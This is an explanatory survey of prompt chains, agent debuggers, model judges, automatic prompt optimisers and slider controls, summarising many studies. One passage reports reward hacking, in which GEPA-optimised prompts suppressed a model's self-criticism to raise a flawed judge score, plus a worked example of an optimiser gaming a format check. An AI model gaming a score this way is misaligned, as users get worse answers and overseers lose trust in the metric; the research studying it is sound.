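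Users can test a chain in three ways. They can run one step alone on their own input, which programmers call a unit test. They can run the whole chain and read each step's output. They can also set a breakpoint, where the chain stops so the user can correct the text before it continues. This helps the user tell whether a later step is faulty or only received faulty input.

Four Google employees (three designers and a developer) each brought a task and some draft prompts and spent an hour with the tool. All four built the chains they had planned, which averaged between five and six boxes. One participant, who wanted to suggest summer activities, added steps to make the chain easier to change rather than to improve its output. The chain listed activities in general and then filtered them for summer, so that another filter could replace that one later.

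Another participant built a chain that wrote an outline for a story, expanded each point into a paragraph and joined the paragraphs. He wanted the story to finish with "The End", so he added those words to the outline. The next step expanded them into a paragraph that read "The End The End The End." Each prompt was reasonable by itself and the fault appeared only when they ran together, so unit tests can't replace running the whole chain.

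The study had no comparison interface, and participants probably picked tasks that were easy to divide. It shows that people with a little prompting experience can build a chain, but not whether their chains worked better than a single prompt would have.

### How errors spread

Suppose a chain has three steps, each right 90% of the time, and the final result is right only if every step is. If errors at different steps are independent, the final result is right about 73% of the time (0.9³). If a person catches and fixes half of the errors at each step, accuracy rises to 95% per step and about 86% for the whole chain (0.95³).

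If the same person checked only the finished result, catching and fixing half of the 27% that are wrong would also bring the share that are right to 86%. Checking each step is therefore worthwhile only if errors are easier to spot or fix there, as they often are. For example, it is easier to notice that one of Alex's three problems is missing from a list than from a warm, fluent paragraph. If people caught and fixed 80% of the errors in the intermediate text, the chain would be right 94% of the time.

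People can also introduce errors into correct text. If the person who fixes half of the errors also damages 5% of the correct outputs, each step ends up right 90.5% of the time and the whole chain is right 74% of the time, which is hardly better than with no checking. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people using AI agents as everyday assistants, similarly found that involving users in planning lowered the quality of the plans overall, especially where the original plan was already perfect. User involvement improved one plan that contained a mistake.

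Errors at different steps are often related. A rambling, ambiguous review may be hard to split, hard to find remedies for and hard to summarise. If the same 10% of inputs cause all the errors at every step, the chain is right 90% of the time. If the errors never fall on the same inputs, it is right 70% of the time. A more general formula doesn't assume independence:

P(all right) = P(step 1 right) × P(step 2 right | step 1 right) × P(step 3 right | steps 1 and 2 right)

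The second and third figures have to come from tests on the earlier steps' actual output. A step that is right 90% of the time on neat, hand-written inputs may do worse on a model's correct but wordy output. A later step can also repair an earlier error, for example by leaving out a silly suggestion, which makes the final result better than the formula implies.

### What later steps can't see

A chain can also fail even when every step does what its prompt asks. In the peer-review chain, the composing step receives the problems and suggestions but not the original review, so it cannot recover anything the first step leaves out. The chain also treats each problem separately, but Wu, Terry and Cai point out that a speaker who is not engaging and also speaks too quietly may need advice that deals with both together. The story chain in *PromptChainer* had a similar fault, because the model wrote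 each paragraph without seeing the others. The story contradicted itself: its character Morris hates eating flies, but by the end nothing "tasted as good as flies".

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured this kind of loss on maths problems. In their main chain of four steps, the first lists the quantities in the problem and what it asks for. In one version, each later step sees only the output of the step before it. In the other, each later step also sees the original problem. Everything else is the same. These are the percentages of 200 competition problems that four models solved, along with their scores when they reasoned through the whole problem in one call:

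| Model | Chain, previous output only | Chain, with original problem | One call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.0 | 55.5 | 79.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.0 | 82.0 | 86.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5 | 78.0 | 81.5 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 55.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |

Extra length doesn't explain the recovery. On a second set of problems, the researchers added text with the same layout but nearly all the words blanked out, and accuracy didn't improve.

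A list of quantities can leave out how they relate. If Ann and Tom have 24 apples and Tom has three times as many as Ann, a list with only "24" and "3" omits the relationship needed to solve the problem. In a three-step version of the chain, Gemma 3 lost 36.5 points when the later steps weren't given the original problem. When the researchers instructed the model to keep "every relationship stated between them" in the list, the loss fell to 7 points. They also tested chains that gave the problem again to only one later step. If a middle step dropped information, giving the problem to the step after it worked much better than giving it to the step before it.

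These chains were quite restrictive, and one of their steps could output only a formula. The models were open ones with at most 24 billion parameters. On the one task outside mathematics that Bu and colleagues could measure cleanly, the loss was smaller. Nobody was reading the intermediate text either, and a person might have noticed that the relationship between Ann and Tom was missing. The remedy is to include the problem, which typically increased the text the models had to read by only 17%. In the peer-review chain, this would mean giving the composing step the original review. The last column is more troublesome for chains in general, because all four models did better in one call than with either version of the chain.

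### Visual builders

By 2025, many tools had extended the idea of a chain to agents. An agent is a model that works in a loop, choosing its next action, such as searching the web or running code, based on the result of the last one. A visual builder lets people draw a workflow that combines agents, fixed steps and branches.

*FlowForge* (2025) describes a builder that proposes several ways to divide a task, then suggests arrangements of agents for each part. Nine people used both FlowForge and LangGraph Studio, an established builder without such suggestions, to make workflows that write the script for a 25-second video about a research paper. On average, they got a first version working in 9.9 minutes with FlowForge and 18.0 with LangGraph Studio, though two people never got one working in LangGraph Studio. Their FlowForge workflows were also more varied. Neither result means that the scripts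 were better. In the paper's separate case study on turning a dataset into an illustrated story, adding steps or agents didn't consistently improve the stories.

A workflow can also be wrong even though its diagram looks right. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of public workflows made with the automation tool n8n, notes that an agent may find the right information and pass it to the wrong step. Such a workflow can run without an error message.

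OpenAI launched a visual canvas of this kind, Agent Builder, in 2025. Users dragged boxes into place, specified the type of each input and output, and previewed runs on live data. In June 2026 the company announced that it was winding the product down, and it has been unavailable since November 30. OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* recommends that users move to code or to agents that take instructions in ordinary language. Companies drop products for many reasons, so the shutdown is weak evidence about whether the canvas helped its users.

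### Debuggers for teams of agents

Agents decide many of their steps as they go, so users often can't inspect the plan in advance. Users then have to work out what went wrong afterwards, from a record that can be very long. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of five agents that exchanged 71 messages about a New York Yankees player's 1977 batting record and still got the answer wrong.

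The AGDebugger tool saves the state of every agent before each message, so the user can go back to any message, edit it and let the agents continue from there. This is the second level of control in *AI Chains*, editing the intermediate text, but here nobody laid out the steps beforehand.

In the first part of the AGDebugger study, six people looked for the errors in two failed runs, one with the full tool and one with a reduced version that lacked resets and the visual overview. They described the errors equally well with both, though five of the six preferred the full tool. In the second part, eight people had 30 minutes each to steer the agents to the right answer in a failed run. Only two succeeded, though the group rated the reset feature 4.9 out of 5. Everyone in this part had the full tool, so the study doesn't show how many would have succeeded without it.

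Participants made 24 edits. Fourteen made an instruction more specific, such as telling the web-browsing agent to sort a table before reading the first row. Both successful participants changed messages near the start of the conversation. Edits to later messages often had no visible effect, possibly because the agents' context still contained all the earlier messages.

People were often unsure whether an edit had worked, since reruns can differ anyway. Suppose a team of agents gets the right answer on 20% of reruns with no edit. Someone who makes five useless edits, running the team once after each, then has a 67% chance of seeing at least one success and may credit the last edit. The agents in this study failed consistently on their tasks, so luck was probably less of a problem there, but users can't assume the same of their own tasks. Rerunning both the edited and the unedited version several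 times guards against this. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps by lining up repeated runs at shared milestones, such as having found the right table, so that developers can see where successful and failed runs diverge. Its evaluation consists only of a case study and expert interviews.

*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) compared a debugger for programming agents with ordinary log files, with six people using each. On questions about what an agent had done, the debugger group scored 67% and the log group 64%. Although the scores were close, the debugger group felt significantly more successful on this task. Average frustration across all the tasks was 2.4 out of 7 with the debugger and 5.4 with the logs.

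The debugger looked more useful for finding faults in the agents' own software. Its users found the bug in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 12 for the other group. One agent's edits never reached the code although its tool reported success, and the debugger revealed this by showing the actual changes to the files. Hutter and Pradel call the difference statistically significant on both bug-finding tasks, but the counts seem too small to support this. On each task, three of five people found the bug with the debugger and one of six found it without. If the debugger had no effect, four successes among eleven people would still split at least this far in its favour about one time in five.

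In *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that summarises a run at three levels, from the overall plan down to single operations, and marks which parts failed. Twelve developers reported an average of 3.67 failures with it and 2.25 with chronological logs, and their confidence rose from 3.42 to 4.50 out of 5. They also agreed more with one another. However, the researchers had no list of the true failures to check these reports against. The participants may have agreed partly because they had all read the same summary, which a language model wrote and which could have been wrong.

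Editing long runs by hand is slow. *DoVer* (2025) automates this by making a small change to a failed run, running it again and checking whether the agents get further. Unlike a summary, this tests a suspected cause directly.

### Do visible steps still help?

The original argument for chains was that models in 2022 were poor at reasoning in several steps and at writing long texts without repetition. Current models plan and carry out long tasks by themselves, and would probably write the review of Alex's presentation well from one prompt. The large preference for chained results with LaMDA is therefore a poor guide to how much a chain would help today.

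Evidence from programming is mixed. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a 2024 result in which a system called Agentless fixed software bugs more effectively with three set stages (find the fault, repair it, check the repair) than agents did with their own plans. But *Harness Engineering* (2026) cites a later agent that solved about 74% of the problems in a standard bug-fixing test with deliberately minimal software around the model. It proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that additional structure brings diminishing returns.

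Reports from companies are mixed too. In *A Chain-of-Thought Prompt Engineering Framework for Automated Technical Specification Generation* (2026), a team asked Copilot to write a full technical specification from a single prompt. The drafts were plausible but generic, and they left out sections of the template without any warning. The team then switched to separate phases for structure, content and checking. It used these phases for all its later work, so there is no controlled comparison.

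*Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes a recommender-systems team that moved away from a fixed chain. Its engineers had fixed the order of reading, checking and repair in code, but they had to keep adding branches for new kinds of research paper. They then let the agent choose its own steps, while keeping an independent auditor and outside limits on permissions and budgets. The agent sometimes kept reading without settling on a proposal, or reopened a broad investigation after a minor comment. The team therefore required a complete proposal first and revisions afterwards, which brought back a short chain.

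As a compromise, people can set the outline and let the model fill in the details. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), another survey, describes this as a way to keep flexibility while reducing the risk that a model skips a necessary part or adds an irrelevant one. This approach also suits people who don't know how to divide a task, since the model can propose the steps and the user can correct them. The results of *Plan-Then-Execute* suggest that some of those corrections will make the plan worse.

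Apart from any effect on output quality, visible steps let people inspect and change the work before it is finished, which remains useful as models improve. For example, a writer may want to choose which of six good suggestions go into a review. A model that plans its own work can still stop and offer the list, although the steps it displays may not match what it actually did. A later section discusses this problem. Stopping matters most before irreversible actions. As Epperson and colleagues point out, resetting the agents to an earlier message doesn't unsend an email, so a person has to check the email before the agent sends it.

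## Scoring outputs and letting software rewrite the prompt

A new wording, a different set of examples or an extra step in a chain is worth keeping only if the outputs get better. A user can judge ten outputs by reading them, but for hundreds, most tools calculate a score. Software can then rewrite the prompt to raise that score.

### What a score measures

The simplest score compares each output with a reference answer that someone wrote in advance. Since exact matching is often too strict, many tests count shared words instead. If p is the share of the output's words that appear in the reference, and r is the share of the reference's words that appear in the output, then

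F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

Suppose the reference answer is "Bill Clinton". The answer "President Bill Clinton" has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.8. "Not Bill Clinton" also gets 0.8. Reference answers take time to write, and they suit date conversion much better than writing a toast, which has many good answers.

A code check is a short program that tests one property, such as whether a reply has fewer than 80 words. It takes little compute and always returns the same result for the same text, but it can't detect whether a short reply is rude. Human ratings come closest to what users want, though people are slow, sometimes disagree, and are worse than a program at counting words.

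A model judge receives the output and a question such as "Is this reply polite?" It can assess qualities that are hard to put into code, and it costs much less than human graders. However, its verdict can depend on how the question is worded, as seen earlier, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) lists other known weaknesses. When a judge compares two texts, their order can affect the result, and judges tend to favour text they generated themselves. A judge can also give the same verdict every time and still disagree with people.

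Some tools combine several measures into one score, which then depends on how each measure is weighted. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a composite score that gives 65% of its weight to correctness on maths problems, 20% to format and 15% to whether the model replied at all. A wrong answer in the right format therefore gets 0.35. The paper treats plain accuracy as its main measure, but someone who saw only the composite could mistake better formatting for more correct answers.

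### Do model judges agree with people?

On narrow yes-or-no questions, good model judges agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), two people checked software designs against 852 specific criteria and agreed on 89.6% of them. A single model verdict matched a person's 89.9% of the time. Some of this agreement is luck, since two graders who each passed 70% of the criteria at random would agree on 58%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck, was about 0.75 in both comparisons, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

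Broad qualities such as novelty and importance are harder to score. *InsightPro* (2026) had three experts rate 72 research ideas on qualities like these. The experts' scores correlated at 0.57 with one another, 0.59 with GPT-6 Astra's, and 0.43 with those of a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B. Astra matched the experts' level of agreement on every quality except soundness. Astra did well as a judge, but a correlation of 0.57 also means the experts often disagreed, so a single overall score hides real differences of opinion.

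Model judges did worse on answers to doctors' questions. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compared model judges' rankings of AI systems with those of clinical specialists. The judges generally picked the same winner as the specialists, but the average correlation with the specialists' rankings was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8. A jury of several models had a correlation of about zero.

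A judge's agreement with people also depends on who those people are. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) used 1,600 summaries that two groups had rated. The same judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts' scores but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers' scores. The crowdworkers weren't rating at random, and the experts' scores predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge's did. Using a judge 64 times larger didn't close the gap. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

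*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that well-prompted judges reach human levels of agreement in subjective domains. That may be true on average, but users whose taste differs from that of the people in those studies still need to know whether the judge matches their own taste.

### EvalGen: choosing checks that match the user's grades

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) built EvalGen to answer that question. It extends ChainForge, the comparison tool described earlier, and starts from a prompt and a set of outputs.

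GPT-4 first reads the prompt and proposes criteria in plain language, such as "no hashtags" or "fewer than 100 words". The user edits the list and decides whether code or a model judge should check each criterion. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each one, because any single check may test the wrong thing or crash. EvalGen runs all the checks on the outputs.

In the meantime, the user grades a sample of outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. EvalGen compares each candidate check with these grades using two figures. Coverage (C) is the share of the user's bad outputs that the check fails, and the false failure rate (F) is the share of good outputs that it also fails. The tool combines them into an alignment score:

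alignment = 2 × C × (1 − F) / (C + 1 − F)

For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check with the highest alignment if its false failure rate is below a limit. A report card then shows how well the chosen checks match the grades. The user can run these checks on every output and inspect the results in a table.

In EvalGen, a thumbs-down doesn't indicate which criterion an output failed. If a user rejects a reply for being rude, a word-count check that correctly passes it still loses coverage. Several people who tried the tool asked to grade each criterion separately.

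Shankar and colleagues tested EvalGen on 100 product descriptions, 49 of which they had marked as bad. They chose the criteria themselves and graded 16 outputs for it. EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while nine checks from SPADE, a fully automatic predecessor, caught 49%. Both sets also wrongly rejected 39% of the good descriptions (about 20 of 51). On summaries of medical conversations, both tools caught only a third of the bad outputs. Choosing the criteria by hand helped on one task, but neither tool's checks could replace reading the outputs.

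### People change their criteria while grading

Nine practitioners experienced in building language-model software then used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. The task was to extract up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised at how well the suggested criteria matched what they wanted. Participants' ratings of whether the finished checks agreed with their grades ranged from 1 to 6 out of 7, with an average of 3.8.

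A common reason for the low ratings was that participants were still unsure of their own criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two people first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most items to be proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

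Even a settled criterion could be ambiguous. Two participants who wanted no hashtags got the same code check, which looked for the # symbol. One only wanted the symbol removed, so the check worked. The other didn't want "Nike" extracted from "#Nike", and grading outputs didn't help because every candidate check was based on the same misreading. A third participant, who was unsure about hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

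Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before looking at outputs, and they doubt that more time would settle the criteria. One short session on an unfamiliar task can't establish that. People who have worked on the same product for a year might have much firmer criteria. But criteria are likely to drift whenever someone starts a new task, which is also when they are most likely to be choosing a prompt.

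It can reverse a comparison between prompts. Suppose two prompts extract names from tweets, with these invented results:

| Standard | Prompt A passes | Prompt B passes |
|---|---|---|
| Every item must be a proper noun | 70% | 60% |
| Most items must be proper nouns | 75% | 90% |

A user who picked A under the first standard should switch to B under the second, even though no output has changed. If the user changed standards halfway through grading, the score mixes the two and doesn't measure how well the outputs meet either one. A tool can reduce this problem by storing the outputs, recording which version of the criteria each grade used, and having the user regrade the earlier outputs. Software that has been rewriting the prompt to meet the old standard also has to start again.

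### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

DSPy, an earlier framework, lets programmers specify the inputs and outputs of each step of a program and leaves the wording of the prompts to an optimiser. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) describes one of its optimisers, MIPROv2, which drafts several instructions, collects worked examples from successful runs, and uses the scores so far to decide which combination to try next.

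A score shows that a prompt failed but not why. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, therefore also use written feedback. GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) needs a starting prompt, a set of tasks, and a scoring program that can return comments as well as a number. It sets some tasks aside for validation, then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool of candidates and run it on a few of the other tasks.
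2. Give a language model the prompt, the outputs, the scores and the comments, and have it write a better prompt. In the holiday task, a comment might be "Easter has no fixed date; the answer should be 'moves'."
3. Run the new prompt on the same few tasks, and discard it if the average score hasn't risen.
4. Otherwise, score it on all the validation tasks and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the validation tasks. In a chain, GEPA rewrites the prompt for one step at a time.

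The choice in step 1 is unusual because GEPA doesn't always pick the candidate with the best average. Suppose there are three candidates and four validation tasks:

| Prompt | Halloween | Harriet Tubman Day | "yesterday" | Easter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | wrong | 75% |
| B | right | wrong | wrong | right | 50% |
| C | right | right | wrong | wrong | 50% |

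GEPA ignores C, because A does at least as well on every task and better on one. A has the top score on three tasks and B on two, so GEPA picks A 60% of the time and B 40%. It keeps B because B contains something useful about Easter that A lacks. In a test with the small model Qwen3 8B, this rule gained an average of 12.4 points over four tasks, compared with 6.1 for always refining the leading prompt. The rule may matter less with newer optimisers, since *GEPA-Curator* (2026) found little difference without it.

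### Gains, costs and successors

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks, including maths, fact-checking and following precise instructions. GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2, while MIPROv2 raised it to 58.7. The GEPA runs cost $86 in total. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA also scored higher on average than reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, and used about a sixth as many trial runs.

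The largest gain, from 38 to 69, came on HotpotQA, where the model had to search for documents to answer a question. The starting prompt for the second search was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA replaced it with a page of advice, such as to look for what the first search had missed instead of rephrasing the question. A person who understood the task could have written much of this, so the result shows that GEPA can improve a bare prompt, but not that it outperforms a good writer.

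Some of the gains may also be smaller than they first appeared. Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity is Enough*, reran the published prompts five times each. GEPA's prompt for AIME 2025, a maths competition with 30 questions, originally scored 59.3% but averaged less than 50.7% in the new runs.

Dumitrescu and colleagues, who work for the software company UiPath, also propose a simpler method. A single agent studies up to 15 of the worst results, groups the errors by cause, rewrites the prompt and tests it again, usually for five rounds. The method matched or beat GEPA on most of the same six tasks and cost $17.40, compared with $64.50 for GEPA at current prices. But it keeps only one line of prompts, so an early mistake can persist. On an insurance task, an early revision added an instruction to answer in plain text instead of through the required tool. Every later version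 kept that instruction, and GEPA scored 10 points higher.

In *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers*, Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026) remove the loop. They give a coding agent a file of past runs and ask it to write a better prompt. The agent counts errors with its own programs before reading individual cases, so it can find, for example, that 123 of 284 calls to one tool were duplicates. One pass costs about $1.60. The method raised scores by an average of 16.6 points over four tasks, compared with 10.9 for GEPA on the same data. GEPA and a similar optimiser caught up when they had separate validation data, and the coding agent then led on only two of the four tasks. Each test had 40 to 50 cases, so the exact margins are uncertain. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) also reports that an agent beat GEPA with the same number of model calls. GEPA is still the usual standard of comparison,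 but a general-purpose agent now often does as well for less money.

### A higher score and a worse prompt

All of these methods optimize for the score they are given. Suppose a user has a list of 100 holidays, 80 with a fixed date and 20 that move from year to year. The user wants each fixed date written as two digits, a slash and two digits, and "moves" for the other 20. If the only score is a code check for the date format, "moves" fails the check even when it is the right answer.

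The user's own prompt produces 80 dates, four of them wrong, and 20 correct uses of "moves". The optimiser looks at the 20 outputs that failed the check and adds an instruction: "Always answer with a date in the form 00/00." The results are now:

| Prompt | Passes the format check | Right for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user's | 80% | 96% |
| Optimised | 100% | 76% |

Retesting on new holidays would catch a score that was due to luck, but it wouldn't catch this problem, because the improvement in format is real and the new prompt would pass the check again. The user has to grade some outputs directly or add a check for movable holidays.

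*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) reports the same effect with GEPA. In one of its three tasks, a model had to link two words through a chain of familiar phrases and then list possible flaws in its answer. A model judge read the whole reply and marked each link as valid or not, so admitting a flaw could lower the score. The optimised prompts tended to stop the model from criticising itself. Across the three tasks, GEPA generally raised the score it was optimising and lowered a second score that reflected what the researchers wanted.

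For this demonstration, the researchers told the optimiser to look for loopholes, because the models they used for it seemed reluctant to exploit them otherwise. The experiment shows what a flawed score can lead to, but not how often that happens by accident.

It also shows that changing prompts instead of weights has an advantage, since a person can read the result. The harmful instructions were usually in plain language. When another model removed them, the intended score rose and the optimised score fell. But reading the prompt won't reveal everything. If the model already avoids criticising itself, the optimiser doesn't need to add an instruction to do so.

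### Search or hand-tuning?

Automatic search has outperformed hand-written prompts on some tasks where the right answers are known. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) used GEPA to improve prompts for model judges, with verdicts from human specialists as the reference. Accuracy rose from 58% with a hand-written prompt to 73% on one type of judgement, and from 69% to 89% on another. *GFlowPO* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on six reasoning tasks that it hadn't mastered. Hand-written prompts averaged 71.2, GEPA 76.8 and the paper's own search method 77.5.

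The hand-written prompts in these comparisons were weak baselines. In *GFlowPO* they did no better than a plain request. The customer-support prompt that scored 69% did worse than always giving the most common answer. When Giummarra and colleagues started from a carefully tuned prompt in a pilot, neither of their two optimisers improved on it, so they switched to one-line starting prompts to leave more room for improvement. GEPA then raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on maths problems from 82.8% to 90.4% but did not improve it on HotpotQA. Their version of HotpotQA supplied the documents with the question, so there was no search to improve.

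Prompt optimisers may help strong models less. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) reports no improvement from four families of optimiser on strong reasoning models. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tried six optimisers on eight models and found that performance improved, stayed the same or got worse, depending on the combination. An optimised prompt may also work well only on the model it was optimised for. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found that hand-written prompts beat GEPA's on some models other than the one used in the search, although Agrawal and colleagues had found that prompts optimised for Qwen3 8B also helped GPT-4.1 Mini. A search is still worth trying when a reliable score exists, since it now costs a few dollars and the user can keep the old prompt if the new one does no better on cases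 not used in the search.

Few teams let software rewrite their prompts in 2025. In a survey of 53 deployed agents, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 79% used prompts written by hand, with or without a model's help, and 9% used an optimiser. Practitioners said they preferred methods they could control and understand.

People's involvement is most needed when the goal is a matter of taste or is still changing. A score alone doesn't remove that need. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used GEPA to look for an instruction that would make a model approve of users' behaviour in the same cases as a human respondent did. After about 8,000 scored attempts, GEPA had not found a better instruction than the original. Perhaps no general instruction can let a model predict one person's verdict on each case, or perhaps the small model couldn't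 follow such an instruction.

*Promptimizer* (2025) has the most direct comparison between automatic search and people using an interactive tool. Sixteen students built filters to catch either political hate speech or rich accounts of food culture in YouTube comments. The automatic and interactive versions started from the same filter and ran for three rounds. In the automatic version, ProTeGi, an older search method, rewrote the prompt using the student's labels. In the interactive version, the tool grouped the filter's mistakes by cause and suggested rules. The student could choose among these rules, explain a particular mistake or edit the prompt directly.

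On 100 comments that each student had labelled, the interactive filters had an average F1 of 0.756 and the automatic ones 0.749, a negligible difference. F1 combines precision, the share of caught comments that should have been caught, with recall, the share of comments that should have been caught and were. Yet all 16 students preferred the interactive version, and on average they rated its filters as better. Their perceived control rose much more than their measured control. The researchers suggest that a few memorable fixes, or the effort the students had put in, may have influenced the ratings.

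The score may also have missed a benefit. The students labelled all the test comments before they began refining their filters, and at least one changed their mind about some comments while refining. If that student's filter matched the new opinion, the test would have counted the improvement as an error.

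## Sliders, menus and other controls over model output

Automatic search needs a score, and matters of taste rarely have a good one. A writer who finds a draft too stiff may want an easy way to ask for a slightly less stiff one. Sliders and other widgets offer this by replacing some of the words in a prompt.

The same slider can work in three ways. Suppose a user moves a formality slider from 3 to 5 out of 7. The software can rewrite the prompt, for example by replacing "formality: 3/7" with "formality: 5/7". It can change token probabilities to make formal wording more likely. Or it can change the model's activations, the internal numbers from which the model computes those probabilities. Users can't tell from the screen which method the tool uses, but the method affects how finely they can adjust the text, which models the tool can use, and what else changes along with formality.

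### Widgets that rewrite the prompt

*PromptCanvas* (Amin, Kühle and colleagues, 2025) presents a workspace for creative writing that runs on GPT-4o. The user's text sits on a canvas with widgets around it. Each widget has a title and a value, such as "Tone" and "gloomy", or "Three Pigs' Names" and three names that rhyme. Based on the draft, the tool suggests up to four widgets at a time, and users can also make their own. When the user presses a button, the software puts every title and value on the canvas into a fixed template, adds the whole text, and prompts the model to revise the text to match.

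This works with any model that accepts a prompt, including the strongest commercial ones. It also keeps the instructions in view, whereas one participant said that in ordinary chat an old prompt "goes out of the window". But the meaning of "gloomy" and how much else changes still depend on the model. It returns the complete text each time, at a temperature of 1.06, so sentences unrelated to any widget may change too. One participant felt that editing a widget had changed only the relevant part of the story, but the study didn't check this.

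Eighteen people wrote an email and a short story once with PromptCanvas and once with a chat interface. On a standard questionnaire about support for creativity, PromptCanvas scored 82 out of 100 and chat scored 62. Participants reported less mental demand and frustration with PromptCanvas. They typed an average of 4 prompts with it and 11 with chat, although they could also give PromptCanvas instructions by filling in widgets. Nobody graded the emails or stories, so the study provides little evidence about measured control. One participant thought the end result "might be very similar" and the difference was in the effort.

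### Turning a word up or down

In *From Words to Widgets*, Zhang and colleagues present Malleable Prompting, a tool that lets users select a phrase in their prompt and turn it into a widget. Its menus and number steppers rewrite the prompt. If the user picks "camera" from a menu attached to the word "hardware", the software replaces "hardware" with "camera". Its sliders and switches change the model's token probabilities instead.

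For a slider on the word "funny", the software runs the model with the phrase and without it each time it needs a new token. It then combines the two results:

log p(with slider) = log p(without the phrase) + λ × [log p(with the phrase) − log p(without the phrase)]

The slider sets λ to one of seven values from 0 to 3. At 0, the phrase has no effect. At 1, the probabilities are the same as if the user had typed the phrase, and above 1 the software exaggerates the phrase's effect. A switch allows only 0 and 1.

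Suppose that a token which would begin a joke has a probability of 2% without "funny" and 8% with it. For simplicity, treat all other tokens as one, whose probability falls from 98% to 92%. At λ = 2, the joke token gets 0.02 × (0.08/0.02)² = 0.32, and everything else gets 0.98 × (0.92/0.98)² = 0.86. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so the software divides each by their sum, which makes the joke token's probability about 27%. Here are all seven positions:

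| λ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the joke token | 2% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 27% | 43% | 61% |

Equal steps on the slider change the text by different amounts. The first step adds 2 percentage points to the token's probability and the last adds 18, because each step multiplies the token's odds by about the same factor. In practice "funny" would favour several tokens at once, and they would share the probability, so this one would probably end up below 61%.

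The effect also builds up, since each chosen token influences the ones after it. In one of the paper's examples, a slider on "enthusiastic" is applied to an announcement of a campus event. At λ = 0 the announcement begins "Join us for Campus Sustainability Day". At λ = 3 it begins "Get ready to celebrate, connect, and make a difference", but the date and programme are the same.

When several sliders are active, the software works out the effect of each phrase separately, compared with the task alone, and adds the effects together, so the model never receives "funny" and "professional" in the same prompt. Given both words, it might produce a dry humour that suits an office, but adding two separate effects may not produce the same result. The method also takes more computation. With three sliders, the model has to run five times for each token, though it can do these runs in parallel.

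### Does one step on the slider move the text by one step?

Zhang and colleagues compared their steering method with numeric instructions such as "formality: 2/7" at the start of the prompt. With perfect calibration, each step on the scale would raise a model judge's rating, also out of 7, by 1. The average increase was 0.61 with steering and 0.32 with instructions.

The judge was only moderately reliable. Its agreement with three of the researchers, corrected for chance, was 0.41, while model judges can reach about 0.75 on narrow yes-or-no questions. A seven-point scale leaves more room for disagreement, and random errors shouldn't favour either method. The larger risk is that the judge reacted more strongly to exaggerated wording than a person would, which would favour steering.

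The slider in this test also differed from the one users get. It ran from λ = −10 to λ = 10, with 0 at position 4 and 3.33 at position 5. The researchers found that the effect stopped growing at about 3.33, so they gave the final slider a maximum of 3. All seven positions of the final slider therefore lie between positions 4 and 5 of the tested one. The figure of 0.61 shows that the method can move text a long way, but it doesn't measure how far one step moves text in the finished tool.

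Results varied widely between traits. For "tense", the slope was 0.10 with instructions and 0.99 with steering. For "friendly", it was 0.34 with instructions and only 0.10 with steering. Among the 35 traits tested, instructions also did better on "agreeable", "generous", "warmth" and "active". Someone writing a letter might want to adjust several of these traits. Steering became weaker as the researchers combined traits, with its slope falling from 0.74 for one trait to 0.43 for three. The slope for instructions fell from 0.45 to 0.26.

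### One more preference met, and a much higher rating

In a user study, 12 people who used language models every day tried to reproduce target texts with Malleable Prompting's widgets and with ordinary chat. They had 15 minutes with each interface to match three versions of an email or an explanation, and each version had four preferences to meet. Scored blind, their texts averaged 3.61 out of 4 with the widgets and 3.31 with chat, a difference that was narrowly statistically significant. Participants rated their sense of control at 6.25 out of 7 with the widgets and 4.08 with chat.

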